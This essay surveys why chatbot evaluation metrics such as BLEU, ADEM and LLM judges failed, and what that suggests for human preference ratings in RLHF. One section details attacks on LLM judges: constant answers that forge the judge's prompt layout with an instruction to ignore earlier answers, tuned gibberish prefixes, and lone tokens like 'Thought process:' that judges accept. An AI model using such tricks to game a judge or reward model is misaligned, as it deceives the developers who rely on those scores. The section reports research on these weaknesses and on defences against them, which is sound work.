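# Why chatbot evaluation metrics failed, and what that predicts for human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness

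## How chatbots are scored and what makes a score trustworthy

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (Soudani, Petcu and colleagues, 2026) traces chatbots back to Eliza, a 1960s program that built its replies from keyword rules. For about two decades researchers have tried, with poor results, to measure how well such programs handle open-domain dialogue, meaning conversation with no fixed task or topic, in which many different replies can be good. Developers gamed some of the measures, others reached saturation (they no longer separated the systems being compared), and human ratings depended on who gave them.

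The companies behind today's assistants show a person two answers, ask which is more helpful or less harmful, and use the choices to compare and train models. These judgements could have the same faults as the older scores, depending on why those scores failed, and there is more than one plausible explanation for that.

### Why open-domain dialogue is hard to score

A program that books flights is fairly easy to grade, because you can check whether it booked the right flight. Casual conversation has no such end point. The obvious shortcut of comparing the program's reply with what a person said at the same point quickly gives misleading scores.

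Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. Someone asks John what he wants to do tonight, and John suggests a movie. The reference, meaning the reply a person gave, is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The chatbot replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The chatbot's reply is fine, but it shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 on BLEU, a standard metric from machine translation.

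BLEU is a reference-based metric, an automatic score that compares a reply with one or more replies written by people. For each length $n$ it finds $P_n$, the share of the reply's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes a weighted geometric mean of these shares and multiplies by a penalty $b$ for replies that are too short:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \log P_n\Big)$$

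The usual choice is $N = 4$ with equal weights $\beta_n$. A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so newer versions add a small smoothing constant. The chatbot could instead have answered, "Nah, I love that stuff, let's do something active." This reply contradicts itself, but 8 of its 9 words and 6 of its 8 two-word sequences match the reference, so its BLEU-2 score is about 0.82.

The same calculation causes fewer problems in translation. The meaning of a French sentence limits how it can be translated into English, whereas a suggestion to see a movie can be answered with a yes, a no, a joke or a question about what's on. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to this large set of correct answers. More references would help, but someone has to supply them, and most dialogue research uses only one.

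### The kinds of score

Dialogue researchers first used word-overlap metrics, taking BLEU and METEOR from translation and ROUGE from summarization. Many also report word-overlap F1, which balances the share of the reply's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the reply. Embedding-based variants compare word vectors, so "film" gets credit for being close to "movie". This helps with synonyms but not with the cinema example, where the reply means yes and the reference means no. Liu and colleagues found that both kinds of metric correlated weakly at best with human judgments.

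A learned metric uses a trained model instead of a fixed formula. Researchers collect human scores for a set of replies and train the model to predict them, and it can then score new replies by itself. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, point to PARADISE as a forerunner. This 1997 framework used linear regression to estimate users' satisfaction from objective measurements of a conversation. Learned metrics for open-domain dialogue appeared from about 2017. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, noted that a developer who has any such metric can let the chatbot draft many replies and send the one with the top score. The metric is then part of the chatbot, so a high score is no longer independent evidence that the replies are good.

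Researchers used human raters throughout because they needed something to check the automatic scores against. In a common format, a person chats with the bot for several minutes and then rates it from 1 to 5. These ratings are easy to average, but one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3. Roller and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are unreliable at rating things on an absolute scale, and that the first system a rater sees can affect the scores they give later ones.

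In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads the conversation so far and picks one of two candidate replies instead of scoring a reply on a scale. Dialogue researchers were already doing this in 2015, before the open-domain learned metrics, so the order given here is approximate. In 2019, a method called ACUTE-Eval extended the comparison to whole conversations, because a bot that keeps repeating itself can look fine in any single turn. Pairwise choices rank two replies but don't show whether either is good.

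The newest kind is the LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human. G-Eval prompts GPT models to score a text on qualities such as coherence and relevance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement statistics, reports that model judges are often more consistent than people but risk reproducing systematic biases. Elizabeth and colleagues got only modest correlations with human scores when they prompted models for a 2025 competition on dialogue evaluation, but they used only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading judges.

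Any of these scores can be used at the item level, to judge single answers, or at the system level, averaged over many answers by one chatbot. Averaging reduces random error. Suppose raters prefer chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's 55% of the time. A single choice is then barely better than a coin toss at showing which chatbot is better. With 1,000 choices, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so A's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging does not reduce errors that the raters share. If they all tend to prefer longer answers, 1,000 choices will only make the wordier chatbot's lead look more certain.

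### From a choice between replies to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

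*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected human comparisons of chatbot replies. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two possible replies at each turn, and the reply they chose became part of the conversation. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or for help with a piece of text, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, so that the conversation would get worse and expose more of the model's weaknesses. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The first batch of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

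A reward model reads a conversation with a reply at the end and returns one number, $r$. The difference between two such numbers stands for the probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two replies' scores to predict how often each will be chosen. If the scores are equal, each reply should be chosen half the time. The higher-scoring reply should be chosen 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 88% if it is 2. Adding 10 to every score changes no predictions, because the differences stay the same. Fitting the model means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $r$ is a reply's score and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$.

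The same curve also applies to whole systems. Bai and colleagues had workers chat with two models at once, counted how often each model won, and converted the win rates into Elo scores, the scale used in chess. One unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

In the last step the assistant writes replies to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards whatever scores higher. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model had written. The reward model, and not a person, judged the replies at this stage. A small penalty discouraged the assistant from drifting away from its starting point:

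$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{assistant} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant's distribution of replies has moved. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty was so small that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary.

A reward model is therefore a learned metric, and Elizabeth and colleagues treat it as related to PARADISE. Roller and colleagues saw using a learned metric's score to steer the chatbot as a weakness of such metrics, but in RLHF this is the reward model's purpose.

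The rating task also has a precedent in dialogue research. Three months earlier, in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had tested a method they called pairwise per-turn evaluation. After every message, a crowdworker saw a reply from each of two chatbots, chose one, and continued the conversation from it. The task differed from Anthropic's mainly in what workers were asked to do. Smith and colleagues gave workers a persona to play in small talk and asked which reply they would prefer in a long conversation, or which sounded more human or more interesting. Bai and colleagues asked about help and harm, and sometimes drew both replies from the same model. The two formats are similar enough that findings about the older test should be some evidence about the newer one. Smith and colleagues compared their method with four other ways of using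 human raters and found that none was best for every pair of chatbots.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process that, as Lambert describes it, also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Preference ratings are still used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data from reinforcement learning.

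### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality its users want to know about. BLEU is perfectly reliable, since it will give the reply about the Turing film a 0 every time, but it is barely valid for dialogue.

In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), language models rated people's symptoms of depression. Each model's scores for the separate symptoms were highly consistent, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency) of 0.91. Across raters, though, that consistency had almost no correlation with validity (0.02). A model can form one overall impression of a person and score every symptom to match, whether or not the impression is right. By contrast, raters tended to be more valid when their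 scores held up under rewording (correlation 0.71) or their repeated runs agreed (0.76). Reliability can therefore be decent evidence of validity, but that depends a good deal on which kind of consistency is measured.

The opposite case, validity without reliability, is possible only in a limited sense. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, explains that two measures with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ cannot correlate more strongly than $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.8, even a flawless predictor will correlate with them at no more than about 0.89. The 0.8 here is the reliability of the averaged rating, which can be far higher than that of a single rater. For example, if raters make independent errors and each has a reliability of only 0.2, the average of 16 raters has a reliability of $16 \times 0.2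 / (1 + 15 \times 0.2) = 0.8$.

Helpfulness ratings are harder to validate because nobody has the true value to correlate them with. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows from economists who survey people about how much they value a good. These economists check whether different measures of the same value agree, and whether answers change when theory predicts they should. For example, a helpfulness rating should fall when someone adds a factual error to an answer, and should stay the same when the two answers being compared swap places on the screen.

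### Measuring agreement

For human ratings the usual evidence of reliability is agreement between raters. Raw agreement, $P_o$, is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Some of that would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Take 100 pairs of answers on which two raters make the same choice 63 times, roughly the rate that Bai and colleagues reported between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If each rater picks the first answer about half the time, chance alone yields 0.50, and

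$$\kappa = \frac{0.63 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.26$$

So the raters have covered about a quarter of the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement, which is a less comfortable description than "63%".

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. If raters disagree by an amount $D_o$, and chance alone would make them disagree by $D_e$, alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and on a 1-to-5 scale it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For the 100 pairs above, alpha is also about 0.26.

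Raw agreement misleads most when one label is rare, as "harmful" often is. Suppose two raters check 100 answers for harm, and each flags 5, but only 1 answer is flagged by both. They agree on 92 answers, the 1 that both flagged and the 91 that neither did. Two people who each flagged 5 answers at random would agree on about 90, so kappa is only 0.16. Kappa is also unstable on such data, because the expected agreement is so high that one or two answers can change the result a lot. James therefore points to Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels it uses $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of answers that the raters flag. Here the estimated chance agreement is 0.095, and AC1 is 0.91.

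The two statistics give 0.16 and 0.91 for the same 100 answers. The higher figure is fair for someone who wants to know whether most answers are safe, but badly misleading for someone who wants to find the harmful ones, because both raters flagged only 1 of the 9 answers that at least one of them flagged. Studies with skewed labels do better to report both statistics and the counts. None of these numbers shows whether the ratings are valid. James warns that raters can agree because their guidelines are crude or biased, and can disagree because an item is ambiguous.

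### Four explanations of the failures

The rival accounts of why the earlier scores failed lead to different expectations for preference ratings.

1. Automatic scores were poor substitutes for human judges, in which case asking real people should avoid most of the trouble.
2. Researchers collected human ratings badly, and better questions, raters and statistics can repair them.
3. Raters were never scoring one defined quality, so careful people will go on disagreeing about which answer is more helpful.
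4. A score stops measuring quality once developers optimise for it, however good it was beforehand, and training on preference ratings should spoil them too.

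## First explanation: automatic scores were poor substitutes for human judges

If the automatic scores were the problem, people rating the same replies should have agreed fairly well with each other but not with the scores. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in 2016, and other researchers kept finding versions of it with newer scores.

### Word overlap against a panel of readers

Liu and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers and showed them 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical-support chats. Each conversation came with five possible next replies: a random line from elsewhere in the data, one reply from each of three chatbots, and one that a person had written. The volunteers rated each reply from 1 (not appropriate) to 5 (very reasonable).

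The researchers then split the panel at random into two halves and compared the halves' scores using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the replies in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The halves correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets. BLEU-2, which counts single words and two-word sequences, correlated with the human scores at 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. The best embedding-based metric correlated at 0.23 on Twitter, and no metric of either kind had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu.

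Noise in the human ratings can't explain a gap this large. If the average ratings from two halves of the panel correlate at 0.95, the whole panel's average has a reliability of about 0.97, so a perfect metric could reach a correlation of about 0.99 with it.

Even the 0.36 was mostly an accident. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, pointed out that every line in the Twitter data began with a leftover speaker marker. To see how this affects BLEU-2, suppose the reference is "I am going home" and the chatbot says "I love old films".

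1. With a marker in front, each line has five "words". Two of the reply's five match the reference (the marker and "I"), so $P_1 = 0.4$.
2. One of its four two-word sequences matches (the marker followed by "I"), so $P_2 = 0.25$.
3. The lines are equally long, so there is no length penalty, and BLEU-2 is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.25} \approx 0.32$.
4. Without the marker, one word in four still matches, but none of the three two-word sequences does. $P_2$ is 0, and so is BLEU-2.

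A chatbot could therefore score fairly well by starting its reply with a common word. When Lowe and colleagues removed the markers, BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter fell from 0.36 to 0.065, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a new, larger set of 4,104 rated replies, it was 0.04.

Researchers understandably trusted such scores anyway, because the scores separated chatbots very cleanly. On Ubuntu, one embedding-based metric gave 0.650 to a neural retrieval system and 0.571 to a simpler one, each with a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.003. But the metric's correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu was −0.14 and not significant, so the narrow intervals showed only that it was measuring something precisely. BLEU, at least, was partly measuring length. On Twitter, Liu and colleagues found that BLEU-2 averaged 0.074 for replies close to the reference in length and 0.042 for the others,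 whereas the human scores hardly differed (2.66 and 2.57).

### A competition that used both kinds of score

Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe a 2018 contest for small-talk chatbots. Each bot received a short persona, with lines such as "I recently got a cat", and had to get to know a stranger. The organisers first ranked 23 entries on three automatic metrics:

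- Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that a person actually said next.
- Hits@1, the share of cases in which the bot picks the real next reply out of 20 candidates.
- Word-overlap F1.

The Hugging Face team's entry came first on all three automatic metrics, with a perplexity of 16.28, a hits@1 of 80.7% and an F1 of 19.5.

The organisers then discovered that a program could beat every entrant on F1 by answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like". It scored 19.6. They had built this sentence by picking frequent words from the training data, and the arithmetic shows why so little was enough. If a reply of $a$ words and a reference of $b$ words have $m$ words in common, then

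$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{a+b}$$

The nonsense sentence has nine words, so two matches against an 11-word reference give it a score of $4/20$, or 20 on the competition's scale. Most English sentences of that length contain a couple of words like "i", "to" and "is", and a chatbot that attempts a specific reply will often score no higher.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged the six finalists. The organisers also ran a round with unpaid volunteers but discarded the results. Each paid worker chatted briefly with a bot and rated how much they had enjoyed it from 1 to 4, with 100 conversations per bot. Lost in Conversation won with 3.11, against 2.68 for Hugging Face, although it had picked the right next reply only 17.1% of the time in the automatic round. ADAPT Centre, second on the automatic leaderboard, came last with 1.6. People who took the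 bot's place scored 3.48.

To check whether the workers' preference was a fluke, Dinan and colleagues compared it with the ratings of two annotators, who judged a sample of the conversations without knowing which bot was which. Both also preferred Lost in Conversation, and their comments suggested this was because Hugging Face's bot asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it had begun a reply with a word like "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. The organisers call this explanation tentative, and it rests on a pattern they noticed afterwards in one bot. But it would account for the mismatch, because the automatic metrics score one reply at a time, after a conversation between two humans. A single question is usually a good reply, so these metrics would miss the annoyance of being asked several in a row.

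This evidence against automatic metrics in general is weaker than it may look. The organisers acknowledge that six finalists provided too little data to estimate how well the metrics tracked the human scores. They also think that training an untrained model on any of these metrics would improve its human ratings. In their view, the metrics can separate terrible chatbots from decent ones but are less reliable at distinguishing between similar decent chatbots, which is the comparison developers usually care about.

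### A metric trained on human scores

An obvious remedy is a learned metric. Lowe and colleagues built one called ADEM, short for automatic dialogue evaluation model, from paid workers' 1-to-5 ratings of replies to Twitter conversations. A neural network turns the conversation so far, the reference reply and the chatbot's reply into vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and the score is

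$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c} \cdot (M\hat{\mathbf{r}}) + \mathbf{r} \cdot (N\hat{\mathbf{r}}) - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The first term measures how well the reply fits the conversation, and the second measures how well it fits the reference. The matrices $M$ and $N$ start as the identity, so each term is initially a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Training adjusts the matrices to reduce the squared difference between ADEM's scores and the human ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bring the initial scores into the range 1 to 5.

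ADEM matched human ratings much better than word overlap did. On replies outside the training data, its Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. When the researchers averaged the scores for each system, the correlation rose to 0.95 (Pearson), but there were only four systems, and one of those was human.

A developer with a new chatbot needs a metric that works on systems absent from its training data. To test this, Lowe and colleagues left each of four systems out of the training data in turn and scored only that system's replies. The correlation with human scores averaged about 0.15 and was 0.03 for one system. Some of this drop is to be expected, because one system's replies probably vary less in quality than the replies of four systems together, but a developer evaluating a single new chatbot has the same problem.

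In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) took Twitter replies that human raters had given an average of at least 4 out of 5, altered or replaced them in simple ways, and scored the results with the ADEM metric.

| Reply that ADEM scored | Mean score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | – |
| Same words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
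| Same words, jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Most words replaced by synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| The conversation so far, repeated | 3.03 | not reported |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 | 87% |

Reversing the words left ADEM's average score unchanged, but it changed individual scores, which rose about as often as they fell. The scores before and after reversal correlated at only 0.52, so ADEM's output depended on word order.

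The formula and the training method explain much of this. Squared error penalizes large misses heavily, so a model that can't tell good replies from bad ones does best by guessing near the middle. ADEM's scores for the human replies had a standard deviation of only 0.34 on a scale from 1 to 5. A reply that repeats the conversation probably scores higher because $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is then close to $\mathbf{c}$. If $M$ is still near the identity, the first term is roughly the dot product of a vector with itself, which is large.

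The formula is also linear in the reply. For a fixed conversation and reference it reduces to $\mathbf{a}^T\hat{\mathbf{r}} - b$, so moving the reply's vector in one particular direction always raises the score. Sai and colleagues used this to calculate vectors that would score above 4.6, then looked for real tweets with similar vectors. They also scored every reply in a database of 470,000 tweets and kept the highest-scoring one for each conversation. These replies averaged 3.93, well above the original human replies. Human annotators gave ADEM's top-scoring replies an average of 1.9, because most of them had nothing to do with the conversation.

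### Scoring without a reference

BLEU, F1 and ADEM all need a reference reply, while reference-free metrics score a reply from the conversation alone. USR and FED, both from 2020, are early examples of reference-free metrics. FED uses DialoGPT, a language model for dialogue, to assess each turn. A later metric, UniEval, is a trained model that answers yes/no questions about a reply.

Most developers of such metrics check them against human ratings of ordinary replies. In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) argue that this is not enough, and cite a case from a 2023 competition for chatbot teachers. Adding "teacher:" to the start of a reply raised its score on DialogRPT, a metric trained on Reddit data. Stray speaker labels had similarly inflated BLEU scores seven years earlier.

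For their own test, the researchers took 160 conversations from two datasets and made 20 bad or doctored replies for each one, including stock phrases, ungrammatical replies, and replies with speaker labels or repeated text. They counted how often a metric scored these above the human reply. On DailyDialog, a set of short everyday conversations, UniEval scored a copy of the previous message, either alone or in front of the human reply, above the human reply 76% of the time. On Topical-Chat, where the replies are about three times as long, replies that repeated earlier text outscored the human reply only 4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the longer replies made repetition easier to detect. UniEval's developers had also trained it on data from Topical-Chat, so a metric can look robust on familiar data and fail badly on other data.

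Vasselli and colleagues also tested LLM judges, and found that a small change in how the score is calculated made a surprisingly large difference. In the direct version, the model names a whole number from 1 to 5. In the weighted version, the score is the average of the five numbers, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each:

$$S = \sum_{v=1}^{5} P(v) \cdot v$$

A model that assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5 gives a direct score of 4 and a weighted score of 4.4. With GPT-4o as the judge, direct scores agreed slightly better with human ratings on DailyDialog (a rank correlation of 0.56, against 0.53 for weighted scores). But speaker labels fooled the direct version 27% of the time and the weighted version only 3%, partly because whole-number scores produce so many ties. Choosing the version that correlated better with human ratings would have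 meant choosing the one that is easier to fool.

Averaged over all the attacks, the weighted GPT-4o judge failed on 3% of the DailyDialog replies and 1% of the Topical-Chat replies. This result supports the first explanation. If automatic metrics were poor substitutes for human judges because they captured too little of the conversation, better language models should produce better substitutes, and on this test they did.

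### Constant answers that beat LLM judges

But those attacks were crude, and nobody had tuned them to the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested tuned attacks on three popular benchmarks in which GPT-4 grades the answers. They entered "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question. Two of these benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, report how often GPT-4 picks a model's answers over a reference model's. On the third, MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers out of 10.

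Answers that simply tried to persuade the judge, such as "Pick me!" or a paragraph declaring itself accurate and complete, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The null model's successful answer exploited the format of the judge's prompt. The judge receives the question, the two answers and its instructions as one block of text, and the null model's answer imitates that layout. It contains an instruction to ignore the earlier answers, followed by a fake question ("Output nothing") and two empty answers to it. GPT-4 tends to choose the first of two identical answers, and the fake labels attribute the first one to the null model. The wording also works when the benchmark swaps the order of the original answers.

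To strengthen the attack, Zheng and colleagues added a string of gibberish to the front. They changed it a piece at a time and kept the changes that made the judge more likely to pick the null model. They tuned the string on questions from a different dataset, so the cheater doesn't need to know the benchmark's questions.

| Benchmark | Best verified model | Constant answer, written by hand | Constant answer with tuned gibberish |
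|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate adjusted for length) | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

Weaker judges were only slightly safer. With two Llama 3 models as judges, the handwritten answer won under 3% of the time on AlpacaEval, perhaps because these models are worse at following instructions, including forged ones. A tuned version won about 95% of the time with both. A cheater could also attach the forged text to real answers, which would be harder to spot on a leaderboard than a model that never answers.

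Zheng and colleagues tested two obvious defences, and both failed. The first was to keep the benchmark's grading template secret and publish only paraphrases. The attack, tuned on the paraphrases, still won 92% of the time on the real template. The second was to filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability. With a threshold loose enough to let through all of GPT-4's normal answers, the filter missed the handwritten attack.

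Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, had more success with a related problem. They studied judges that compare an answer with a known correct one, mostly in maths and science, so their results don't carry over directly to open-ended helpfulness. Some judges accepted a lone colon as a correct answer. On one mixed set of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%. The researchers cut 20,000 model answers down to their opening sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, including kinds missing from the new training data, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on normal answers (a kappa of 0.90).

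Benchmark developers have also changed their judges since 2024. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that Arena-Hard's official setup now uses Gemini 2.5 with a correction for style and offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative. *JudgeArena* (2026) presents a toolkit for running AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with an open-weight judge by default, which its developers plan to keep updating. A string tuned against a 2023 version of GPT-4 may well have no effect on these judges. But an attacker can tune a new string against the new judge, and the Llama results suggest that this takes little more than access to it. Retraining on known attacks, as Zhao and colleagues did, looks more promising, though a determined cheater would look for attacks that the retraining didn't cover.

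### Would human ratings escape?

According to the first explanation, BLEU, F1, ADEM and the LLM judges went wrong where they departed from human judgement, so developers who collect preference ratings directly from people should avoid these errors. This is surely right for the most blatant errors. Zheng and colleagues assumed that human raters would never choose their constant answers, and it is hard to imagine a careful reader preferring "i am you to do and your is like" to a real reply.

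The experiments support little beyond that, because nearly all of them used human ratings as the standard of correctness. They can show where a metric disagrees with the raters, but not where the raters share an error. Raters may share some errors. Lowe and colleagues warn that people often give high scores to short, generic replies, which suit almost any conversation, and that a metric trained on those scores will do the same. In ConvAI2, 14% of the winning bot's replies repeated something it had already said, often to someone else, compared with 3% for Hugging Face's bot. Dinan and colleagues note that this could tire regular users but probably had no effect on workers who exchanged only a few messages with each bot.

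What the raters have to judge also matters. In pilot surveys for ADEM, workers agreed fairly well on how appropriate a reply was overall (a median kappa of 0.63). They agreed much less on how specific it was to the conversation (a kappa of 0.12) and how much background knowledge the conversation required (0.05). Lowe and colleagues dropped the questions with low agreement and kept the overall score. This was sensible for training a metric, but it means that people provided a usable standard for overall appropriateness and not for the dropped questions.

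The judges behind the 0.95 figure also had an easy job. All 25 of Liu and colleagues' volunteers came from one computer science department, so they probably had similar ideas of a sensible reply, especially in technical chats about Ubuntu. The researchers excluded the two volunteers who agreed least with the rest, which can only have raised the agreement, though two people out of 25 can't have made much difference.

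I would expect the choice of replies to matter more.

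## Second explanation: human ratings were badly collected and can be repaired

The replies in Liu and colleagues' experiment ranged from random lines to ones that people had written, so it isn't surprising that the two halves of the panel agreed about them. Researchers who asked people to rate whole conversations with chatbots often got much messier results. Ji, Graham and colleagues argue in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) that better procedures can fix this. They think that people can judge chatbots well enough, but that researchers let careless raters in, mixed harsh raters with lenient ones, and rarely checked whether chance could explain the difference between two chatbots.

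### Trouble with raters in two competitions

ConvAI2's volunteers talked to the bots through Facebook Messenger or Telegram. One volunteer typed little except "Bye", got replies such as "OK." and "What video games?", and gave the conversation 5 out of 5. Another had a sensible chat about dogs and hockey and gave it 4. Dinan and colleagues found that many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or against the instructions. They had no systematic way to pick out the good ones, so they discarded the whole round. This was a loss, because the volunteer round was closer to ordinary chatbot use than the paid round.

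Paid workers also tended to rate the models higher than the volunteers did. A similar gap appeared in the sample of conversations that two of the organisers rescored:

| Rater | Lost in Conversation | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 3.29 | 2.80 |
| First organiser | 2.78 | 2.47 |
| Second organiser | 2.71 | 2.00 |

The order was the same each time, but the first organiser gave the winner almost the same score as the paid workers gave the runner-up. Anyone who compared scores from different raters would have concluded that the two were tied.

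Amazon had similar trouble on a far larger scale in the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams. In *Conversational AI*, Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018) report that a user who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of 15 bots at random, without learning which one. Afterwards the user rated the bot from one to five stars on how they felt about speaking with it again. So many people gave answers like "three and a half" that the organisers started accepting fractions.

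Individual users' ratings were very noisy. *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, by Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, reports a standard deviation of 1.5. The maximum on a 1-to-5 scale is 2, which would require half the users to give 1 and the other half to give 5. Users' ratings averaged 3.0, while those from a separate group of over 2,000 "engagement evaluators" averaged 2.4. Yet the two groups' scores for the bots correlated at 0.93 (or 0.90, according to another passage of the paper).

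Averaging explains how such noisy ratings can put the bots in a stable order. The evaluators scored about 10,000 conversations, or nearly 700 per bot if the bots got equal shares. If their ratings were as spread out as the users', the standard error of each bot's average was only about 0.06 points.

The cause of the 20% gap is less clear. Ji and colleagues describe the lower-scoring group as Amazon employees acting as experts. Venkatesh and colleagues, who ran the evaluation at Amazon, say they recruited Alexa users and asked them specifically about engagement. If so, the question changed along with the raters. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect people score a bot more harshly when they are paying attention to whether it is interesting. Ji and colleagues add that outsiders can't check the correlation, because Amazon didn't publish the data.

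### Five procedures for the same chatbots

Smith and colleagues used the same chatbots to compare their pairwise test, in which workers choose a reply after every message, with four other procedures:

- **Pairwise, whole conversation:** a worker reads two finished conversations, each between a person and a different bot, and chooses the better bot.
- **Pairwise, self-chat:** a worker makes the same choice, but each bot has been talking to itself.
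- **Single bot, each turn:** a worker talks to one bot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- **Single bot, whole conversation:** at the end of the same chat, the worker rates the bot from 1 to 5.

With each procedure, workers answered questions on preference, humanness and interest. The main bot was BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, set to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. Workers compared it with the same model without the minimum length, a BlenderBot with 90 million parameters, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit but not fine-tuned on dialogue. The table shows how often the main bot won, with the range across the three questions.

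| Procedure | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, each turn | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Pairwise, whole conversation | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Pairwise, self-chat | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Single bot, each turn | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Single bot, whole conversation | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

No procedure favoured the main bot most strongly in all three comparisons. Per-turn choices were best at distinguishing it from the model without fine-tuning, whose replies often didn't fit what the person had just said. Smith and colleagues think such mismatches are obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easier to miss when reading a transcript.

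The comparison of reply lengths is the most troubling for anyone who relies on pairwise choices. The two bots were the same model with a different setting. The longer replies won 73 to 85% of the time when workers saw the bots side by side, but only 52 to 65% when workers rated each bot separately. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the bots side by side makes the difference in length more obvious. Workers who chose the longer replies often gave reasons like "detailed" and "information", while those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct".

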